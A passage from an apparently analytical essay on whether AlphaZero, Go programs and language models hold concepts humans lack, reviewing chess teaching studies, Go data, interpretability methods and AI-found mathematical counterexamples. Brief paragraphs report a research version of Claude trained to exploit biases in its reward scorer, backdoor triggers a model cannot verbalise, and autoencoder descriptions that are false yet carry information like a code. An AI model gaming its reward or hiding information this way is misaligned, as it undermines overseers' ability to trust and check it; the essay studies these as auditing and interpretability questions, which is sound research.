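Suppose the concept vector is (2, 1) and k is 1. If the first direction for human games is (1, 0), the closest match is (2, 0), which leaves an error of 1. If the first direction for AlphaZero's games is parallel to the concept vector, the error is 0, and the novelty score is 1.

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

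The formula in the published paper builds the concept vector from vectors with one entry per position, but a concept vector has one entry per activation. Anyone repeating the calculation would need to correct this. Like the missing margin, it is probably an error in the write-up rather than in the calculation.

Passing the filter is fairly weak evidence of novelty, because it shows only that AlphaZero's games represent a concept better than human games do. A concept that human games represent almost perfectly would pass if AlphaZero's games represented it slightly better. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which gives those games an advantage. Researchers could check the filter by extracting vectors for familiar concepts, such as king safety, from AlphaZero's games and scoring them in the same way. If many of those passed, a positive score would be little evidence that people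 don't know a concept.

An idea that was missing from grandmasters' games before AlphaZero could also have become common among strong players by the time anyone extracted it from the network. Schut and colleagues mention *Game Changer*, a 2019 book that analysed some of AlphaZero's characteristic ideas, and other researchers have asked whether players have since adopted them.

### One concept, two puzzles

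Schut and colleagues illustrate one surviving concept with two puzzles. In the first, a grandmaster used White's ninth move to put the bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead (9.Bg5). Black drives it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as if the bishop had gone to e3 at once, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

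That pawn matters a few moves later, when White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The compensation is long-term, since White just continues to develop its pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, gives another reason for provoking the pawn move. If White plays the bishop to e3 at once, Black can exchange a pair of knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn, with a good position. That advance is less effective when Black's pawn is on h6.

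In the second puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 (21.Qd2). The move has obvious uses, such as protecting a pawn on f4 and keeping an opposing knight out of e4. It also prepares a plan that appears five moves later in one of AlphaZero's lines. White pushes the pawn in front of its king from b2 to b4, where Black's queen can take it with check. White then moves its king from b1 into the corner, brings its queen to b2, sacrifices a knight, and moves a rook from the h-file to the a-file, with the better position. Human players are usually reluctant to give up a pawn that shelters their own king.

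In both puzzles, White makes a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual sacrifice. The researchers admit it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The method produces a vector and a set of examples but no explanation, so they offer their descriptions as a best attempt to capture something complex.

For further clues, Schut and colleagues built a graph linking the extracted concepts to human ones. The weight of a link depends on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The concept from the two puzzles has a positive link to White's "space", the amount of territory a player controls, which suggests that the plan tends to gain space. The link in the other direction is negative. They suggest this is because space is easier to gain when White starts with little of it. The links to and from "recapture" are both positive,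 perhaps because White gives up material and wins some back later.

These interpretations are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the graph and could probably have explained the opposite signs as well. The graph also contains 29% of all possible links, according to the preprint, so an extracted concept is likely to be linked to several human concepts whatever it represents.

### A new concept or a new use of old ones?

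Schut and colleagues accept that a new chess concept may be closely related to general ones that players already know, such as sacrifices and structural weaknesses. They argue that it can still be new if it ties those ideas to particular arrangements of pieces that call for different play. They also point out that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because words refer to ideas people already have. A new concept might need a new word. This is a good reason not to dismiss the concept just because its description sounds ordinary. But the same argument could be made for a meaningless vector, so it is not evidence that the concept is new.

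Schut and colleagues regard the concept in the two puzzles as a new combination of known elements. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a given position. Human players learn to associate certain ideas with certain positions, while AlphaZero developed its own associations. It also puts less weight on material than humans do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

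Another of their examples fits this explanation. White's queen and rooks are lined up to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Chess players know about regrouping pieces, but few would consider it in the middle of a promising attack.

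The Lichess post argues that the grandmasters may not have lacked any concept. Players often see an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line, or because weighing several ideas is harder than finding them. In the first puzzle, a player could consider provoking the pawn move but reject it after failing to see that the queen sacrifice works. If that happened, the grandmaster's choice reflected weaker calculation rather than a missing concept.

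Search alone cannot explain how AlphaZero plays these positions. The researchers picked positions where the two networks disagreed before any search, and the students learned to imitate the teacher's network without search. But the studies of Leela showed that a network can do some calculation itself, so the students might have become better at calculating certain kinds of sacrifice. That would count as learning a concept only if they handled the different cases in the same way.

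Researchers could test whether AlphaZero uses the extracted concept by altering the network's activations. Schut and colleagues note that a known limitation of concept-based methods is the difficulty of showing that a concept affects a network's output. Lin and colleagues showed this for single features in Leela by switching them on and off. Schut and colleagues have published the AlphaZero puzzles, but only researchers with access to DeepMind's private code could run the test. They could reduce the activations along the extracted vector and check whether the network still favours 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2. If it favoured both moves less but played the same in unrelated positions, the two puzzles would depend on something that AlphaZero treats as a single pattern. If nothing changed, the vector would still be useful for finding instructive puzzles, but there would be little reason to call it one of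 AlphaZero's concepts.

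## Could human experts learn the extracted concepts?

Whether or not AlphaZero uses the extracted vectors, each one can be used to select puzzles for people to study. Schut and colleagues gave some of these puzzles to four of the world's strongest chess players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions to similar puzzles. They probably learned something, but the experiment was too small and lacked the comparison needed to show that they learned the particular concepts.

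### Three rounds of puzzles

In the first phase, each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three concepts (one grandmaster had four concepts). In the second, they went through the same puzzles again and were shown AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase, and never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

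Schut and colleagues asked the players, who worked at home, to spend two hours on each test and one hour on the lesson in between, which allowed 7.5 to 10 minutes per test puzzle. For each puzzle, the players gave a move or a ranked list of candidates and wrote down their thoughts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes contained faulty reasoning. Deciding whether reasoning is faulty takes judgement, so ideally the marker would not know which phase an answer came from.

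| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

To protect the players' privacy, the researchers do not say which scores belong to which player. Each player studied a different set of concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

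### Checking the statistics

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is correct, since the players solved 11 more puzzles across 13 concepts. The standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is, must be wrong. The paper does not list the change for each concept, but its published counts let us calculate the smallest possible standard error.

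A player can only gain or lose whole puzzles. The 13 changes must add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. They vary least if five are +2, three are +1, three are 0 and two are −1. The squares of these changes add up to 25, so the standard error is

√[(25 − 11²/13) / (13 × 12)] ≈ 0.32

Any other set of changes that fits the counts gives a larger figure. The published 0.12 may be the result of a missing square root, because squaring a standard error of 0.35 gives about 0.12.

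The correction makes the evidence much weaker. With the published figure, the average gain is seven standard errors above zero, which would almost never happen by chance. With the smallest possible figure, the gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero. A standard t-test then gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in fifty. A sign test is less sensitive because it counts only how many concepts went up or down and ignores the size of each change. With eight up and two down, it gives a p-value of 0.11.

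Both tests also treat the concepts as independent, although each player contributed three or four of them. A player who was tired when first tested would have a low starting score on all their concepts. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions. Without that player, the total rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a smaller improvement.

### Learning a concept or learning AlphaZero's style?

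Even a real improvement would not show that the grandmasters learned these concepts. Every player practised the same concepts that appeared in their final test, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply start looking for quieter or stranger moves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster sacrificed a bishop to attack, while AlphaZero made a modest pawn move that kept its advantage. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional". A player who applied that lesson could do better on many of the later puzzles without grasping what the puzzles for any one concept had in common.

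Schut and colleagues accept that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They reply that players at this level already do so routinely, so priming should affect them less than weaker players. That is plausible, but the players missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase, so a hint about the kind of move to look for could have helped a lot. The student networks also got better at chess in general, not only at the concept they had practised.

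The study could have included a control without more grandmasters by giving each player both tests on a few extra concepts that they didn't study in between. If scores on those concepts had risen as much as on the studied ones, it would have meant that the players had learned something general. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes another suitable design, which was used to teach people two basic chess tactics, forks and pins. All the learners saw recommended moves, but some got useful explanations, some placebo explanations and some none. Those tactics are familiar and people wrote the explanations, but researchers could use the same design to teach AlphaZero's concepts.

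### When AlphaZero's move is not the only good one

Scoring answers by agreement with AlphaZero usually makes sense because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human. But Schut and colleagues did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly short tactical puzzles. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook and the grandmaster preferred a different move. The researchers admit that there were many other viable moves and that the puzzle taught little.

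In another puzzle, AlphaZero offered a pawn exchange that forces a draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also draw without risk and give a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero treats all drawing moves as equal. A player who adopted its choice here would score higher in the experiment but win fewer games. The grandmaster was using something only humans know, so the mismatch is not evidence of a gap in human knowledge.

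The scoring may also have missed some learning. In the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that these players had learned the concept but fell back on more familiar strategies. To test this, the researchers could count how often the players mentioned AlphaZero's moves before the lesson.

The players' answers show how hard it is to tell from a move which concept a player used. In one concept, a quiet move prepares an unusual sacrifice, as when AlphaZero provokes a pawn move with its bishop. One player solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. The answers to those two were also bishop moves, one tying an opposing rook to the defence of a pawn and the other discouraging a pawn advance. But the researchers' lines for these puzzles contain no comparable sacrifice, and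 restraining an opponent's pieces is a standard part of chess strategy. The player may have learned AlphaZero's concept or just recognised the familiar part of it.

The opposite happened with a concept about playing for space when behind in material. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance but missed the queen manoeuvre that went with it, and the answer still counted as correct. Afterwards, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there. The researchers conclude that the player did not learn this concept and might need more examples.

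It is also unclear how new the concepts were to the players. They called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", but one described a quiet pawn move by AlphaZero as strong and still "within [the] human perspective". At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style well, having studied its games closely as a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' paper.

### Concepts chosen because they were teachable

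The 13 concepts are not a representative sample of AlphaZero's concepts, because Schut and colleagues kept only those that another network could learn. Even if the grandmasters had mastered all 13, that would not show that people can learn machine-only concepts in general, since the excluded ones may be harder to learn.

The failures are equally weak evidence of what people cannot learn. The players had one hour and four examples per concept, and they could not play on against AlphaZero to see what was wrong with their moves. Schut and colleagues propose giving players more time and allowing this kind of interaction. They also say only a larger study could support statistical conclusions. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with other grandmasters.

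### Move 37

Go provides a longer record of experts learning from a machine. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a match. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to limit the opponent's expansion. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move.

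*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers recollections from people who worked on AlphaGo. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that when AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. They had learned to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. Silver says that players now consider the idea reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

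If so, people could have learned the idea in move 37 but hadn't yet discovered it. It was also a new use of the shoulder hit, which every professional already knew. Anyone can copy the move by putting a stone on the fifth line, but to have the concept behind it, a player would need to know when such a move works and when it wastes a turn.

The same distinction applies to joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go. Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the human joseki during training and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study and use these sequences. A player can memorise one without understanding why it is better, so its popularity alone does not show that people have learned a new concept.

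### Did Go professionals understand or memorise?

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. It used the Go program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of the professionals' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

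Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel one. After AlphaGo, novel moves began to come earlier in the game. They also became much better. The table gives the average quality of moves in points on the researchers' index, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI:

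| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, leaving known sequences went with a clear loss of quality. Afterwards, novel moves were nearly as good as the others.

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though 99% of games no longer match any previously played sequence by move 21. Players also got better at replying when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line.

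These results show that players do more than recite whole openings, but they could still be memorising shorter sequences. A joseki occupies one corner, so a player can repeat it from memory even when the board as a whole is new. Professionals can also use a program to prepare for an opponent's likely departures from a known sequence. Some of the improvement could therefore come from memorising many local patterns, although choosing the right one for a new position takes some understanding.

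A natural experiment described in the review *Computers and chess masters* gives better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. However, military service may also have left the army players less time to practise. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

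Professionals have not come close to matching the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero is rated at 5,185 Elo points and that no human has exceeded 3,900. With a gap that large, a human would expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand. Some of the gap comes from the programs' search, so the gap does not measure how many concepts people are missing.

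### A change in style

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined the kinds of positions that professionals are willing to play. The researchers measured "strategic tension", the extent to which unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. They measured the strength of each link by adding stones at random and using KataGo to see whether control of the two places changed together.

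Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If the only link is between two groups and has strength 1, the tension is 1. If three groups are all linked to each other with strength 1, the tension is 2. High tension means a player can't easily settle one part of the board without affecting others.

Professional games since 2016 have more tension than earlier ones, which brings them closer to games between strong programs. Yet professionals have not adopted some simpler habits from tournaments between programs, such as playing further from the previous move. This suggests that they took up a broader way of playing instead of copying where the programs put their stones.

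The timing complicates this explanation, because tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, so human style may have been changing for other reasons. Professionals also make more mistakes as unresolved fights accumulate, while superhuman programs' error rates stay low. Players seem to have learned to enter complicated positions, but not to handle them as well as these programs do.

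### Patterns taken from KataGo

None of these studies of Go identified a concept inside a network and then looked for it in human play. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, took a step in that direction by extracting patterns of stones from KataGo. They looked for stones that matter more together than they do separately. For two stones, the calculation in its simplest form is

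I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the network's estimate of White's advantage. If v is 1.1 with both stones on the board, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0 with neither, then I is 0.6. That part of the advantage exists only when both stones are present.

The researchers chose ten stones in a position and ran the network on all 1,024 boards made by keeping or removing each one. They looked for combinations that appeared in many of the resulting patterns, and measured how much each combination favoured White or Black. Professional players, who were also co-authors, helped choose 50 combinations and tried to explain them.

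Some of the extracted concepts made sense to the professionals. In one position, adding a white stone to a combination lowered its value for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other concepts confused them. For example, one combination of three stones favoured White by 1.00, while another that shared two of those stones favoured Black by 1.15.

A pattern that puzzles professionals might be a concept that only the machine has, but it might also be a mistake, like KataGo's faulty judgement of ring-shaped groups, or an artefact of the extraction method. The method removes stones, which can leave far more of one colour than the other. This rarely happens in real games, and the network's estimates were odd on such boards. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, but some distortion may remain. They did not test whether studying the patterns improved anyone's play.

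### A controlled experiment outside board games

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test, which the grandmaster study lacked, though with a much simpler task. In the test, 1,155 people recruited online played a game in which each of ten moves along a network of links wins or loses points. The obvious strategy, taking the largest reward available each time, earns at most 2,000 points. A better one accepts three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. A learning program found the better strategy after about five minutes of training.

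The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, chosen at random, three of the first-generation players were copies of the program. From the second generation on, each participant chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing each player's average score but not whether the player was human. The participant watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and later played new networks alone.

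In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy. In all 15 groups with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in nine of them people were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines were gone. Every network was new to the participant, so copying a sequence of moves would not have worked. In each later generation of these groups, about 30% to 50% of the players described the strategy in writing, which hardly anyone did in the groups without machines.

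This is much clearer evidence than the grandmaster study that people can learn a general strategy from a machine's examples. But accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is a familiar idea, and the participants only had to learn that it worked in this game. The researchers also chose the task so that the strategy would be hard to discover but easy to learn. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves were too complex for participants to learn and pass on. More time might have helped, since half the participants in the main experiment finished the session in under 14 minutes.

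## Do language models hold or produce ideas that humans lack?

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. But language models, the networks behind chatbots, begin by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, nearly all of it written by people. Those people use human concepts when they write, so a network that learns the same concepts will predict better. For example, a model that can tell sarcasm from sincerity is more likely to predict correctly how a conversation continues.

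Developers then train the models further, partly by rewarding answers that people like, which favours human ways of thinking and talking. But they also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where they reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, whatever method it used. This is closer to how AlphaZero learned, and the best models now do better than any person on some of these tasks.

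Rewarding a system for results can lead it away from human habits. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs learned to communicate in human language and then received rewards only for succeeding at a task together. The programs' messages drifted from ordinary language but remained useful to them. The programs might only have been expressing distinctions people already make in a private code. Still, a language model could get nearly all its concepts from people and add a few of its own.

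### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues call such additions "xeno-representations". In their notation, M contains the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H contains the ones that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the rest, M \ H. Schut and colleagues used the same letters for chess, but their H also included things that only humans know.

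Whether a feature counts as a xeno-representation depends on what "adequately" means, and Pierucci and colleagues do not say how closely a human concept has to match the feature. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, to a piece of music that avoids the expected final chord, and to an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. A person would say that each case overturns an expectation. They suggest that the model might be tracking something more precise, which the human concept only approximates. If an approximate match is good enough, the imagined feature is a familiar one. But under a stricter standard, a model that draws the line between cups and bowls slightly differently from us already has a xeno-representation.

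Their formal argument compares the number of properties with the number of possible descriptions. They treat a property of a network's internal state as a set of possible states. For instance, "the model is representing Paris" is the set of all states in which it does so. If there are infinitely many states, a theorem of Georg Cantor shows that there are too many sets of states to put in a numbered list. Descriptions in English, mathematics or computer code are finite strings of symbols, which can be numbered starting with the shortest. Some properties must therefore have no description.

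Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. A network with N states has 2ᴺ properties, and each can be described completely by listing the states that have it, but most have no short description. For example, a layer with just 20 activations, each either on or off, has about a million states and about 10³¹⁵⁶⁵³ properties. There are only 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a page with 3,000 characters from a set of 100 symbols, so almost none of the layer's properties could be described on one page.

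We can learn very little about language models from this count, because it includes every arbitrary collection of states, whether or not a network has learned to recognise it. An untrained network has as many properties as a trained one, and so does a set of 20 light switches. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are not representations, and they call it an empirical question whether trained models use any that humans cannot interpret.

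The infinite version of the argument can't apply to anything a real model does, because the model's code and weights are a finite description of every distinction it computes. That description may be far too long and obscure for anyone to learn from, but a counting argument can't establish whether a shorter one exists. People also have many concepts they can't describe well, such as what a friend's face looks like.

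Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. One is a state halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Any two vectors have a point halfway between them, so, as they acknowledge, this state matters only if the model uses it systematically. Another example is a feature that makes distant words more likely to share some detail of spelling. They say people could describe this feature completely, so it would not be a xeno-representation.

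### Tools that look for familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues are more persuasive when they suggest that researchers have mostly not been looking for concepts that humans lack. A network could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding concepts that people already have. They compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens. Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled, and methods that find a direction for a personality trait start from a description of that trait. Some methods need no labels, but researchers still tend to judge them by whether people can make sense of the results.

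The published findings are therefore not a fair sample of what models represent. That weakens one argument against machine-only concepts, but it isn't evidence for them, because researchers would also keep finding human concepts if a model that learned from human text had no others.

A small network that learned modular arithmetic shows two ways the search for alien concepts can go wrong. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers found that the network had learned, without being taught, to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotation, using Fourier analysis. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, points out that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier analysis. Someone without that training might have mistaken a familiar idea for an alien one. By the same reasoning, if the network had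 used mathematics that nobody knew, the researchers might have seen only a mess.

### How much goes undescribed?

Researchers can also measure how much of a model's activations a set of descriptions fails to capture. The remainder could include concepts that humans lack, but it could also include many other things.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Sparse autoencoders rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features. The researchers found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures. The reconstructions failed to account for up to 35% of the variation in the activations.

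Some of what was missing is probably familiar but rare. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tend to appear only in larger sets of features. A set that includes San Francisco may not include a small village. They call even their largest set, with 34 million features, incomplete. About 65% of those features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words), so there is nothing to label.

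A sparse autoencoder can also miss a concept that people deliberately put into a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. AI agents that investigated the model with a sparse autoencoder trained on general text found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a biased scorer.

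Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a different method, in which one copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The score is

1 − (reconstruction error / total variation in the activations)

so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. It is tempting to conclude that words can capture 60% to 80% of what is in the activations and that the rest is beyond words. But each description has fewer than 500 tokens, so some information may be missing just for lack of space. The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, for instance, they might name a king whom the text never mentions.

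An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows how little the score reveals about the truth of the descriptions. The training normally starts from descriptions that Claude writes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports what happened when Claude was told to make its descriptions false:

| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Final reconstruction score | 0.70 | 0.68 |
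| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second copy can evidently rebuild most of an activation vector from statements that are nearly all wrong. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the end of the text still scored 0.67. The wrong statements may also work as a code, if they vary with the text in a regular way. The score alone is therefore not enough to judge whether people can read what the activations contain or whether the contents are alien.

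Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in a model is "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when it meets a certain trigger. The model may be unable to say what the trigger is, even when other tools can detect it. But whoever planted the trigger knows what it is, so a person may be able to explain something that the model cannot put into words.

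### Outside the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest undescribed share of a model's activations. For each token in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the direction in the model's activations that, on average, makes it more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. Adding together a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, gives the patterns they call the J-space, which represent whatever the model is ready to put into words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, leaving at least 90% undescribed.

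Most of the representation of an ordinary concept also lies in the other 90%, so that portion is not a store of alien ideas. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model about various familiar concepts and recorded its activations. Only 6% to 7% of a typical concept's vector was inside the J-space. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped in part of the vector for a different answer. Swapping in the J-space part put the new answer among the model's five most likely on 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the much larger remainder. The J-space is special because of its effect on what the model says, not because it holds the human part of the model's knowledge.

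The same information can be inside or outside the J-space, depending on the task. When the model continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appear in its J-space. If someone asks how many characters a line has, numbers appear there, and changing them changes the answer. In both cases, line length is a concept that humans have.

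Gurnee and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoder features lying mostly outside the J-space mainly represent low-level grammar and bookkeeping. According to Anthropic's summary, fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts do not involve the J-space. Similarly, most English speakers put "big" before "red" in "a big red bus" without being able to state the rule, and linguists can work it out by studying what they say.

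To show that the undescribed part contains a machine-only concept, researchers would first have to find a pattern that recurs in many situations and affects what the model does. A clear label does not guarantee such an effect. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoder features matched something recognisable in the input but had little effect on the network's computation. Researchers would then need to show the pattern to people who might recognise it, as mathematicians recognised Fourier analysis. Pierucci and colleagues propose a search along these lines but do not report finding any machine-only concepts.

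### A counterexample from Claude Fable

Mathematics provides another kind of evidence, because people can study a model's output without looking inside the model. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

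The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the map always sends neighbouring points to different places. The conjecture said that in this case the map must send all points to different places, however far apart they are. The counterexample is

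F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but one can check by hand that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

Finding the map is much harder than checking it. About 1,300 coefficients have to cancel out for the determinant to be constant, and a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says the map looks like "a massive miracle" when written out as above, and he considers it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

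The day after the announcement, Tao published an explanation of most of what had seemed miraculous about the result. It starts from the fact that the polynomial (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor is left on its own. A map that takes a linear polynomial and a quadratic one to their product can therefore send three different pairs to the same polynomial.

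However, if the linear and quadratic polynomials have no common root, a small change to the pair cannot swap roots between them, so among neighbouring pairs the product determines which root belongs to which polynomial. Tao rules out common roots by requiring that a standard quantity, the resultant, equal 1. This also excludes trivial duplicates, in which one polynomial is doubled and the other halved. The map then sends some distant pairs to the same place but never neighbouring ones, which is what a counterexample needs.

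The last obstacle is that the allowed pairs form a curved four-dimensional space, while the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice. For one type of slice, a polynomial change of variables turns it into ordinary three-dimensional space, and working through the algebra gives Fable's map, apart from trivial differences. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why that type of slice works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen take a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*, using simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they can't explain the numbers in front of them.

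Of the three grades of absence, the counterexample fits "undiscovered". It was a single object, not a concept, and every part of Tao's explanation uses algebra that mathematicians already knew. Nobody can fully explain the slice, but that is not evidence that Fable understood it, and nothing in the formula suggests that Fable had a better explanation than Tao.

### Known tools and new constructions

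Another result from 2026 rests on known ideas. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. As Park describes it, the model used class field towers, a tool that number theorists had developed for different purposes. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and reported that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve it before others could absorb it. The argument combined known ideas in a new way, as did the concept that Schut and colleagues illustrated with two chess puzzles.

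The experts almost certainly understood much of the argument, since they were able to simplify it. But simplifying a proof can mean replacing its central idea with a more familiar one. In that case, the simpler proof shows that people understand why the result is true, but not that they have learned the concept the model used to find it. Finding out which happened would require comparing the original argument with the simpler one to see whether both depend on the same steps.

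AI systems have also produced new constructions and procedures. Pierucci and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, which found new constructions for several open problems and a better way to multiply matrices of complex numbers. If mathematicians can reuse the idea behind such a construction on other problems, it arguably counts as a concept. It would also be a concept that humans could learn but hadn't yet discovered, since reusing an idea requires understanding it.

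### What a proof can hide

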